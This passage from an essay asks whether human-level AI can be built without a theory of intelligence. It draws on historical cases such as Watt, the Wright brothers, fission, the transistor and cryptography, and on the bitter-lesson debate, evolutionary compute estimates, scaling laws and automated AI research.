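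The two sides therefore disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. Neither wanted to slow down invention, and both wanted more understanding. The dispute continued at *Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?*, an event at the Institute for Advanced Study. The abstract of LeCun's talk there calls empiricism a legitimate method, "albeit an inefficient one". LeCun (2019), in *Yann LeCun, seminar talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, 2019/2/22*, adds that the challenge is to develop the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence, and that even a conceptual theory would greatly speed up progress. He thus accepted that theory would help but denied that it has to come first.

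### Dreyfus's alchemists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared AI to alchemy half a century earlier, when most AI programs followed rules that people had written by hand. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a recurring pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Researchers in machine translation soon had a working mechanical dictionary, but five US government agencies then spent about $16 million without getting good translations. Alchemists' success in extracting quicksilver from what looked like dirt had likewise encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

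Dreyfus's charge was much more serious than Rahimi's. Rahimi thought that the methods worked and wanted to know why, whereas Dreyfus thought that they would stop working. He argued that researchers were wrong to imagine intelligence as a continuum along which every success was a step towards the human level. He saw success at logic or draughts, which have explicit rules, as no sign of progress towards understanding language, which he considered beyond any digital computer. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none would.

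Papert was right about digital computers, which now beat every human at chess and translate ordinary prose well. But Dreyfus correctly doubted that longer lists of rules would solve translation, since the programs that came to do it well were neural networks. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who guessed that such tasks might require a computer whose components do not have simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of a neural network, although neural networks run on digital computers.

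The alchemists' goal also turned out to be possible. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from other metals through nuclear reactions, which change the nucleus of the atom. Chemical reactions don't change the nucleus, so more trial and error with furnaces and acids would never have worked. Pessimists about deep learning should worry about this kind of failure, because the alchemists had real successes and kept improving at something other than making gold.

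### The argument in steps

LeCun's reply to Rahimi defended a way of doing research and drew no conclusion about human-level AI. To get one from his examples, an optimist needs an argument like this:

1. Useful machines usually come before the theory that explains them.
2. Human-level AI resembles those machines in the ways that matter.
3. So people can probably build human-level AI without first having a theory of intelligence.

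LeCun's examples are weaker evidence than they look, because all of them are machines that worked. Suppose that inventors start 1,000 projects without a theory and ten succeed. A historian who studies only the successes will find that the machine came before the theory in every case, although 99% of the attempts failed. Estimating an inventor's chances without a theory requires counting the failures too, such as perpetual-motion machines and attempts to make gold.

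LeCun argued that machines came before their theories because theorists prefer simple phenomena, and few of them will study a complicated one until it has practical importance. This is plausible, but if it is true, machines would come first even when a theory would have saved the inventor decades. So the historical order can't show that a theory would not have helped.

Whether the theory or the technology came first also depends on which theory one picks. Information theory came after radio, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s to test the prediction, before radios were sold. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, several years before engineers built electronic ones. LeCun wrote more cautiously in his 2019 abstract that aerodynamics "largely" followed the aeroplane. Asking what a machine's builders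 knew is therefore more useful than asking whether "the theory" came first.

### Watt and Carnot

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, which is the order LeCun described. But Watt knew a lot about heat. In the 1760s he repaired a model of Thomas Newcomen's older engine, which filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Watt noticed that the model used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because each spray chilled the metal and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. He also found by experiment that steam could bring about six times its own weight of well water to the boil. The chemist Joseph Black explained to him that this was due to *latent heat*, which Black had already discovered. To save steam, Watt condensed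 it in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

Carnot wanted to know how much work any engine could get from heat, whatever its design. He argued that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine operates. In the form that later physicists gave it, the limit is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K) can turn at most 1 − 313/373, or 16%, of its heat into work. With steam at 200 °C (473 K), the limit rises to 34%. Watt's engines converted a few per cent, so engineers could improve them a great deal without knowing that a limit existed.

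Watt worked on the steam engine before thermodynamics existed. He needed measurements that showed where one machine was wasting heat, not a theory that covered all possible engines. Later inventors did use thermodynamics. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine, although he had to change the design considerably before it ran.

### The Wright brothers' missing lift

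When Wilbur and Orville Wright began designing gliders in 1899, they already had an equation for lift. NASA gives it as:

*L* = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *c*

*L* is the lift in pounds, *V* the speed of the air in miles per hour and *A* the area of the wing in square feet. *Smeaton's coefficient*, *k*, is the force of the air on a flat plate of one square foot facing a one-mile-per-hour wind. The *lift coefficient*, *c*, is the ratio of a particular wing's lift at a particular angle to the force on a flat plate of the same area. The brothers took *c* from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal and used the established value of 0.005 for *k*. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient*, later engineers had derived that value from John Smeaton's 1759 paper on windmills and water wheels.

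The Wrights designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, made up of 100 for the glider and 150 for the pilot, in a wind of 15 miles per hour. With *k* at 0.005, the equation requires:

250 = 0.005 × 15² × *A* × *c*, so *A* × *c* = 222

But the true value of *k* is about 0.0033. The same wing at the same angle would then lift:

0.0033 × 15² × 222 = 165 pounds

The old coefficient therefore overstated the lift by half. In practice, the glider could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even at a much steeper angle. NASA's *1901 Bicycle Tests* puts the actual lift at a third of the prediction, or about 83 pounds. Correcting *k* explains the fall from 250 pounds to 165, but something else must have halved the lift again.

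The Wright brothers tested Lilienthal's table with a bicycle. They mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a horizontal wheel in front of the handlebars and rode through nearly still air to compare the force on each. In a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wilbur reported that the table implied the wing would balance the plate at an angle of 5°, but it needed 18° (Wright, 1901, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He also traced the error in the earlier calculations to the coefficient, and found that three other sources, including the US Weather Bureau, had already measured more accurate values, about a third lower.

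The Wrights then built a wind tunnel and tested more than fifty wing shapes. Wilbur had been "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong, but the tests showed that it was right for Lilienthal's own wings, which were short with curved outlines. The brothers had applied the table to long rectangular wings. They designed their 1902 glider from their own measurements, and it flew well.

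LeCun is right that the Wrights lacked a full theory of flight. Mathematicians and physicists took roughly two more decades to work out how a wing produces lift. But the brothers had an equation of the right form, noticed that its predictions failed, and tested small parts separately until they knew why, rather than simply building gliders until one flew. This is almost exactly what Rahimi and Recht asked machine learning researchers to do, and the wind tunnel is a good example of Barak's street light.

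### Fission and the transistor

The nuclear reactor is the best example of a machine that people could hardly have built without theory. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the pieces include two or three new neutrons, which may split further nuclei. This chain reaction grows if the *multiplication factor*, the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another, is above 1. If a pile of uranium and graphite starts with 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.99 leaves practically none after 1,000 generations, while a factor of 1.01 produces about 21 million. Someone who stacked up uranium without knowing this would get no useful power from a pile that was slightly too small, and adding a little more uranium might kill them.

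Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial reactor. They had measured the properties of smaller piles and used these measurements, with theory, to calculate how large a pile had to be to sustain a reaction. American scientists were so confident in their calculations for the uranium bomb that they never tested one before the attack on Hiroshima.

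Fission itself, however, was discovered by accident. In 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and were astonished to find barium, whose nucleus is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Experimenters can also miss such a result if they don't know what it would look like. Fermi had almost certainly split uranium in 1934 without realising it, because he expected to make heavier elements and thought that he had.

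The invention of the transistor, a small solid device that amplifies or switches an electric current, also mixed theory and accident. Radio users had been poking wires at semiconductor crystals since the early 1900s to find a spot that picked up a signal, but decades of this did not lead to a transistor. By the 1930s physicists could explain with quantum mechanics how electrons move through such crystals. In 1945 William Shockley, of Bell Laboratories in the United States, used this theory to design an amplifier, which failed. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the inside of the crystal. Bardeen and Walter Brattain followed up this idea with experiments that led to a working transistor of a different design in December 1947. A few weeks later Shockley worked out on paper how a better type, the junction transistor, should operate, and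 Bell built one about two years after that.

The builders of these four machines all needed detailed knowledge, but not of the same kind:

| Machine | What the builders needed | What they could do without |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's steam engine | measurements of steam and of wasted heat | the laws of thermodynamics |
| The Wrights' aeroplane | a lift equation and measurements of wings | an explanation of how wings produce lift |
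| Nuclear reactor | a theory of chain reactions and measurements of materials | a full theory of the forces inside the nucleus |
| Junction transistor | a quantum theory of electrons in crystals | exact calculations for every electron |

These cases support a narrower premise than the optimist's. People can often do without the deepest theory of a machine, but they need to know more about its working parts when half-finished versions are useless. A poor steam engine still pumps some water and a poor glider still produces some lift, so their makers could improve them gradually, but an undersized reactor produces no power. Neural networks are more like steam engines, because even a small network does something measurable and its makers can try to improve it.

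### Whether intelligence is like flight

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, interprets the history of technology in nearly the opposite way to LeCun. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he says that people's failure to understand their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The two men have different kinds of understanding in mind. Watt had no general theory of heat engines, but he could say what any valve in his engine was for. AI engineers can rarely say what a weight in a large network is for because, as Amodei puts it, such systems are "grown more than they are built".

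Still, "unprecedented" is too strong. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was alive. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody could explain how it relieved pain until John Vane did in 1971. Medicine may be a better precedent for deep learning than the steam engine, since doctors often use a treatment because it has worked on many patients rather than because they know how it works. But they have learned to be careful with patients who differ from those the treatment was tested on.

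A more important difference is that progress in flight and steam power was easy to measure, and nobody has a comparable measure of progress towards human-level intelligence. Anyone on the beach could see whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground, and the brothers could measure how far its lift fell short. Steam engineers could measure the weight of water that an engine raised by one foot with a bushel of coal.

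An optimist can reply that the definition of flight was not clear either. Clément Ader's steam-powered machine briefly left the ground in France in 1890, but he couldn't control it, and people still disagree about whether he flew. This disagreement did not stop anyone from building better aeroplanes. Most individual skills also have tests about as clear as the Wrights' test for flight. For example, a chess program wins or loses, and a bilingual reader can tell whether a translation is good.

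Dreyfus objects that progress on such skills may not lead to human-level AI. If human-level AI is just a large collection of skills, as Cremer's definition of HLMI allows, engineers can test them one at a time, and the comparison with flight is reasonably good. But if it also depends on some general ability that these tests miss, engineers could improve every score and still fail, as the alchemists did with their quicksilver. The Wrights' success doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because they knew from the start that they had to get a person into the air and keep him under control.

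Cryptography, the science of secret codes, is a technology whose failures are hard to see. Windows on Theory mentions that Barak, when teaching cryptography, often compares its state before Shannon and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. For centuries people invented ciphers by ingenuity and trusted them until somebody broke them. In 1586 Mary, Queen of Scots, discussed a plot against Elizabeth I in coded letters. The cipher seemed to her to work perfectly, because her friends could read the letters. But Elizabeth's codebreaker could read them too, and Mary was executed.

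Shannon's theory, published in 1949, gave a definition of success that did not depend on whether anyone had managed to break the code. A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if seeing the coded message does not change the probability of any possible original:

*P*(message | coded message) = *P*(message)

For example, suppose a spy wants to send a single digit, 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait". She and her general have secretly agreed on the result of a coin toss. If it was heads, she swaps 0 and 1 before sending, and if it was tails, she sends the digit unchanged. An enemy who intercepts a 1 learns nothing about the order, because heads and tails are equally likely. But if she uses the same toss for two messages, the enemy can tell whether the orders are the same by comparing the digits. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so no inventor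 can achieve it with a short password.

Diffie and Hellman showed in 1976 how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Their method is safe only if a specific mathematical problem is too hard to solve in any reasonable time. It seems to be, but nobody has proved it, so modern cryptography still relies partly on the fact that many people have tried to solve such problems and failed. But codebreakers at least know which problem they have to attack, while Mary's only evidence of safety was that she had not been caught yet.

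Human-level AI could resemble flight in that its makers would be able to see whether it could keep accounts or prove theorems. But, as with ciphers, they might not be able to see whether it would fail in a rare situation or was pursuing goals they had not intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concentrate on the problem of unintended goals in "An Alchemy, Not a Science", Chapter 11 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which discusses how companies try to give AI the right goals. The comparison with ciphers is a better argument for needing a theory to trust human-level AI than for needing one to build it, since Mary's cipher carried her messages without any theory.

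## The argument that search and computing power can replace understanding

Optimists about deep learning argue that, with enough computing power, a search might find a design for human-level AI that no person could have thought up. The Wright brothers tested about fifty wing shapes in their wind tunnel, so they needed good ideas about which ones to test. A computer can try millions of possibilities, and the optimists think this reduces how much anyone has to understand. They support their argument mainly with the history of AI research and biological evolution, and many also suspect that intelligence is too complicated for people to work out.

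### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, an expert on reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that for seventy years AI researchers have repeated the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. He says this helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a more general method that uses far more computation does better. He attributes the mistake to researchers' short time horizons. Computing power hardly changes during a typical project, so adding knowledge is almost the only way to get ahead, but a few years later computation is much cheaper.

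His first example is chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game took this badly and complained that people don't play like that.

Search lets a programmer use computation in place of insight. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead for each player multiplies the number of positions to examine by about 30 × 30, or 900. A computer that is 900 times faster can therefore look one move further ahead for each player without anyone learning anything new about chess.

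Go followed about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers likewise replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks.

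The ten-billion-fold growth in training computation during the 2010s fits this pattern. By comparison, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that vision algorithms became only 44 times more efficient after 2012. But that figure understates the value of new ideas, because it measures how much less computation a new algorithm needs to reach an old score. It leaves out anything the old algorithm could not have done with any amount of computation.

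Sutton's lesson is narrower than optimists sometimes make it. He thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space and objects, are endlessly complex, and that programmers should stop trying to write them down. He wants them to build in general methods for discovering these contents instead, but somebody has to invent those methods. His examples are evidence that AI researchers don't need a theory of chess or speech, but they don't show whether a theory of learning would help. Sutton has since criticised language models, which many optimists consider the best illustration of his lesson.

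All four of his cases also had a clear score, such as games won or words recognised correctly. More computing power lets a program search for a higher score, but it does not determine what should be scored. The pessimists in Cremer's interviews made this complaint about HLMI.

### Brooks's reply

Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that researchers still relied on human ingenuity but had moved it to places Sutton wasn't counting.

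Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, which was then the standard network for recognising images. A greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 40,000 numbers. A layer that connects each of them to 40,000 units needs 1.6 billion weights, and it has to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately for every part of the picture. A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole picture, and a filter of 3 by 3 pixels needs only nine weights. This design builds in people's knowledge that an ear looks the same wherever it appears. Sutton also mentions convolution, as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use. The two men agree on the facts but disagree about how much the remaining human contribution matters.

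Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red. Engineers could collect and label more pictures until the network learned this, but he calls that "sleight of hand", since the knowledge would still come from people. Human knowledge also goes into the choice of architecture and training method. Even Deep Blue fits his argument better than Sutton's account suggests, because people decided which features of a position it should consider, such as the safety of the king. The machine then set their relative importance by analysing thousands of games between masters.

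Brooks also objected to the amount of data, computing power and electricity the approach requires. He pointed out that a network needs millions of examples to learn what a person can learn from a handful, and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing down. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. He concluded that the approach was unsustainable and that only very large companies could afford to continue with it. He was right that only such companies could afford it, but training runs kept growing quickly for years afterwards, largely because those companies bought many more chips.

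An optimist can concede most of what Brooks says about ingenuity, because knowing that a cat may sit anywhere in a photograph is knowledge about photographs and doesn't explain intelligence. One commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right, and that the trick was to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. He added that it is not at all obvious how to do this.

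### Evolution and the luck of observers

Evolution is a more extreme case than any in Sutton's essay because it had no designers at all. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two evolutionary arguments for human-level AI. The first is that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this needs a separate reason for confidence in engineers. The second is that engineers could run a process like evolution on fast computers. Only the second argument removes the need for engineers to understand intelligence.

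Both versions assume that producing human intelligence was not very hard for evolution. We can't infer this directly from our own existence, because observers can only find themselves where intelligence arose. Even if intelligent life arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, its members would still look back and find that evolution had produced them. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

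The effect also matters for estimating how much computing power the search would need. If intelligence arises on only one suitable planet in a million, an engineer who copies evolution should expect to run the whole history of life about a million times to get intelligence.

How much the objection matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. According to the *self-indication assumption*, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the assumption supports the optimists with almost no evidence from the evolutionary record, which some philosophers find suspicious. Under the main alternatives, one has to search that record for evidence unaffected by the selection effect. For example, octopuses solve problems quite well, and their ancestors separated from ours before either had much of a brain.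 Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopuses are better evidence than we are that some of the ingredients of intelligence can evolve repeatedly.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, hypotheses under which intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. They still think the evolutionary argument should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

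### What repeating evolution would cost

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation evolution used. Cotra wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is not quite the same as human-level AI, but the estimate applies to both.

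Cotra assumes that our typical ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that its neurons did the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOP per second. She puts the average population at 10²¹ animals and the time since the first neurons at 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

These are rough guesses, and Cotra says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others. Shulman and Bostrom's figures give a larger total. They allow for 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, which gives 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. A biologically realistic model would need over a thousand times more, and a cruder one perhaps a thousand times less.

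Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That is 40 million billion times less than Cotra's figure. By 2025 outside estimates put the largest training runs at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves this gap:

10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

If a run of that size took three months, it would have to continue for 50 trillion years on the same hardware. Waiting for better computers doesn't help much either. Shulman and Bostrom observed that ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, a rate that would close the gap in about 96 years.

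The search could require even more computing power. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) points out that Cotra counts only the neurons, although simulated animals also need an environment. Simulating a world as simple as the one in the video game *Minecraft* takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, as much as 50 million of Cotra's nematodes, so the extra computation would be negligible if one such world could hold many more nematodes than that. Simulating a realistic planet, with weather and oceans, could take vastly more computation than simulating the brains. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need so much realism, since engineers could design an artificial environment to reward exactly the abilities they want.

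Engineers could also avoid much of this computation by not copying evolution's waste. A great deal of evolution went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Animals often live or die through luck, so survival is a noisy test of how well they think. Evolution also depends on helpful mutations arising by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates which direction to move every weight in a network, using only about as much computation as two further passes through it. Training on human writing saves still more computation, because the network starts from the work of minds that have already evolved.

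Cotra has some evidence that such savings are large. AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game *StarCraft II* as well as very strong human players, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. She estimates that all the nervous systems on Earth together did more computation than that in a single second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish.

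Cotra therefore treated 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper estimate and gave a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. A child's brain performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. The largest training runs of 2025 used 500 times that amount. But Cotra gave only a 5% chance to the hypothesis that training would take about as much computation as a childhood, partly because children are born with abilities that evolved. Her forecast dates were probably too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing the success of scaling, but considers her central forecast of the 2050s no longer plausible.

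Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation an engineer would save by searching more cleverly than evolution. It might be 5 orders of magnitude, 10 or 25. At least 14 are needed to bring Cotra's figure down to the largest training runs of 2025, and most ways of getting them require some knowledge of intelligence. Engineers have to know what to test before they can replace survival with a cleaner test of intelligence, and they have to know which abilities come first to break that test into easier steps. Evolution shows that a search can succeed without understanding, but a search with no understanding at all would take far more computation than a laboratory has.

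### If people cannot work out the algorithm

Even a search that takes a lot of computing power may be the better choice if people can't find the answer by thinking. The *legibility hypothesis* is the claim that the algorithm behind human intelligence, which our genes somehow encode, is simple enough for people to work out and rebuild. People who believe it have good reason to look for a theory of intelligence, while those who reject it will prefer an automated search.

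The size of the genome gives some reason to think that intelligence may be simple enough for people to understand. The genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms, so it contains at most 750 megabytes of information, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Programmers have written larger pieces of software and understood at least some of what they wrote.

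But a short program can be very hard to understand. One example is a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The rule is easy to follow, but no one has proved that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Programmers are also supposed to write software that other people can read, whereas evolution did not select for genes that biologists could read.

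The hypothesis helps to explain why the two camps interpret the same facts differently. A child may need to see only one giraffe to recognise the next, while a network needs many pictures. Someone who thinks the algorithm can be understood will want to find out how the child does it. Someone who doesn't will reply that evolution did the child's earlier training, so a network starting from random weights has more to learn.

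The argument that researchers should rely on search because they can't understand the algorithm behind human intelligence has two weaknesses. First, they may not need to rebuild that algorithm. There might be a simpler way to be intelligent, just as a propeller is simpler than a flapping wing. Second, search could be more promising than theory and still probably fail, as it would if theory had a 1% chance of success and search had a 5% chance. Optimists need evidence that search is making progress, and their best evidence comes from scaling laws.

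### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 such models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that a simple formula fitted the results:

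*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Researchers estimate the constants *A*, *B*, *E*, *α* and *β* from training runs.

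The formula lets engineers decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training text. Training a network with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much computation as that. With computation fixed, a bigger network must therefore be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that DeepMind's model Gopher was much too big for its training data. They tested this by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, on far more text with about the same amount of computation.

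*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for a public collection of web text, with both exponents set equal. After rounding, the formula becomes:

*L* = 1.87 + 521/*N*^0.353 + 1,488/*D*^0.353

The two models used a different collection of text, so this formula can only illustrate the comparison:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
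| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.048 | 0.133 | 2.05 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla will outperform the larger model despite being a quarter of its size, and it did. The formula also implies that further progress requires much more computation. Halving both penalties takes about seven times as many weights and seven times as many tokens, or 51 times the computation.

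An earlier scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, implied that with ten times the computation, engineers should make the network 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the error to the learning rate, or step size, which engineers normally reduce as training goes on. Kaplan's team had timed this reduction for long runs and used the loss partway through to estimate the results of shorter ones, which made training on less text look worse than it is. The team had also tested mostly small networks. Companies followed the 2020 law for about two years and trained networks that were too big for their data. Better experiments corrected the mistake without a theory of deep learning, though a theory might have prevented it.

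*Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes that researchers have disputed the newer law's exact constants. When Tamay Besiroglu and others tried to reproduce the original fit in 2024, they got a value for *E* of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model with a loss of 1.95, this difference halves the improvement that is still possible, from 0.26 to 0.13.

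Chinchilla's practical advice has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to weights, about 20 to 1, hardly changes with the budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may train a smaller network for longer because it will be cheaper to run.

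*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts large runs from small ones, and found that its predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew. Optimists who want to extrapolate to human-level AI need predictions across large differences in computation.

And the formula predicts only the average error, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. The predicted losses of 2.05 for Gopher and 2.02 for Chinchilla mean that the probability they give the right token has a geometric mean of about 12.9% and 13.2%, respectively. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which nobody would guess from the predicted losses.

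A model can learn an important skill with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns arithmetic might reduce its loss on those tokens by 5, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00005. Engineers can't use the scaling law to predict when a model will learn such a skill, or to explain why it does. Several researchers have tried to explain why scaling laws hold at all, but companies use them without waiting for an explanation.

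Much like the Wright brothers in 1900, AI engineers have an equation of a useful form whose constants may be wrong. But the Wrights needed the lift that their equation predicted, while the loss that AI engineers can predict matters only as a means to something else.

### Prosaic AGI

Some optimists claim that no new idea about intelligence is necessary. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term *prosaic AGI* for general AI built without discovering anything qualitatively new about how intelligence works. He suggested that a large network could learn to do what people do quickly and without conscious thought, that simple additions such as a memory could support slower reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could train the whole system. He presented this only as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for.

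Prosaic AGI is a stronger claim than the bitter lesson, because Sutton could be right that general methods win even if nobody has invented the winning method yet. Prosaic AGI still allows engineers to invent better chips, training schedules and architectures, so Brooks's point about human ingenuity is no objection to it. But it is hard to say where this ingenuity ends and a new idea about intelligence begins. A better learning rate is clearly not a new idea about intelligence. A method that let a network learn causes from three examples, as a child might, would probably count as one, although an optimist could still call it a training technique.

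A scaling law alone doesn't support the claim, because it doesn't specify the loss a human-level system would have. The claim also depends on the assumption that a model which predicts human writing well enough must acquire the abilities that went into it. This has some plausibility, since solving the murder helps in predicting the last line of a detective story. But the sums in the earlier example show that a model can reduce its loss for a long time without learning a particular skill, and some skills may leave few traces in what people write. Prosaic AGI is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from what networks have already learned, but the scaling law doesn't predict it.

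### When machines run the experiments

If trial and error is the way forward, an obvious next step is to let AI systems do it. A program can propose a change to a training method, write the code, run the experiment and keep the change if the score goes up. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used a program to design networks for recognising images. The program trained 12,800 candidates on 800 processors and found a design about as good as the best ones made by human experts. Later systems can also change the training code and choose which experiments to run, so they need less help from people.

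Systems that automate programming and analysis save researchers time, but the experiments still need computers. Suppose a project takes six days of programming and analysis and four days of training. A system that did the first part instantly would cut the project from ten days to four, making it 2.5 times faster. A smarter system wouldn't shorten the remaining four days unless it found a way to learn the same thing from less training. A thousand copies could run a thousand projects at once, but only with a thousand times as many processors.

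For the same reason, the share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster its research is going. If AI writes nine-tenths of the code, the company is not necessarily making discoveries ten times as fast, because it may be writing more code than before or waiting for results that the code can't speed up. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by proposing and testing changes, had made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This reduced the total training time by 1%, which is useful on a very large run but far from a runaway acceleration.

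Researchers can save computation by testing ideas on small networks and using only the best ones on large networks. This works if the ideas rank the same way as the networks grow. Kaplan and colleagues' mistake about network size shows that they may not, and an automated laboratory with the same flaw in its methods could repeat the error thousands of times before anyone trained a network large enough to reveal it.

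When experiments are easy to run, more changes get tested, which also produces more false successes. If 1,000 changes make no difference and the test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of them will typically look about 0.3 points better than the original. A careful researcher would repeat the test, and a machine could too, but each repetition uses some of the available computation. Repetition also doesn't help if the score is a poor measure of intelligence.

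Automated research could still become very powerful. It should do best where a quick test is reliable, such as checking whether a program runs faster. Machines could also run the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht wanted, such as deleting one part of an algorithm at a time, which is tedious work that people often skip. Automation might therefore help researchers find theories of deep learning, even as it makes progress without them easier.

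Blind search would remain impractical even if experiments took a thousand times less computation. Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used is more than fourteen orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2025, and a thousandfold saving would cover only three of them. Closing the rest of the gap would require knowledge of where to search, from either people or machines.

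## The argument that a missing theory blocks the way

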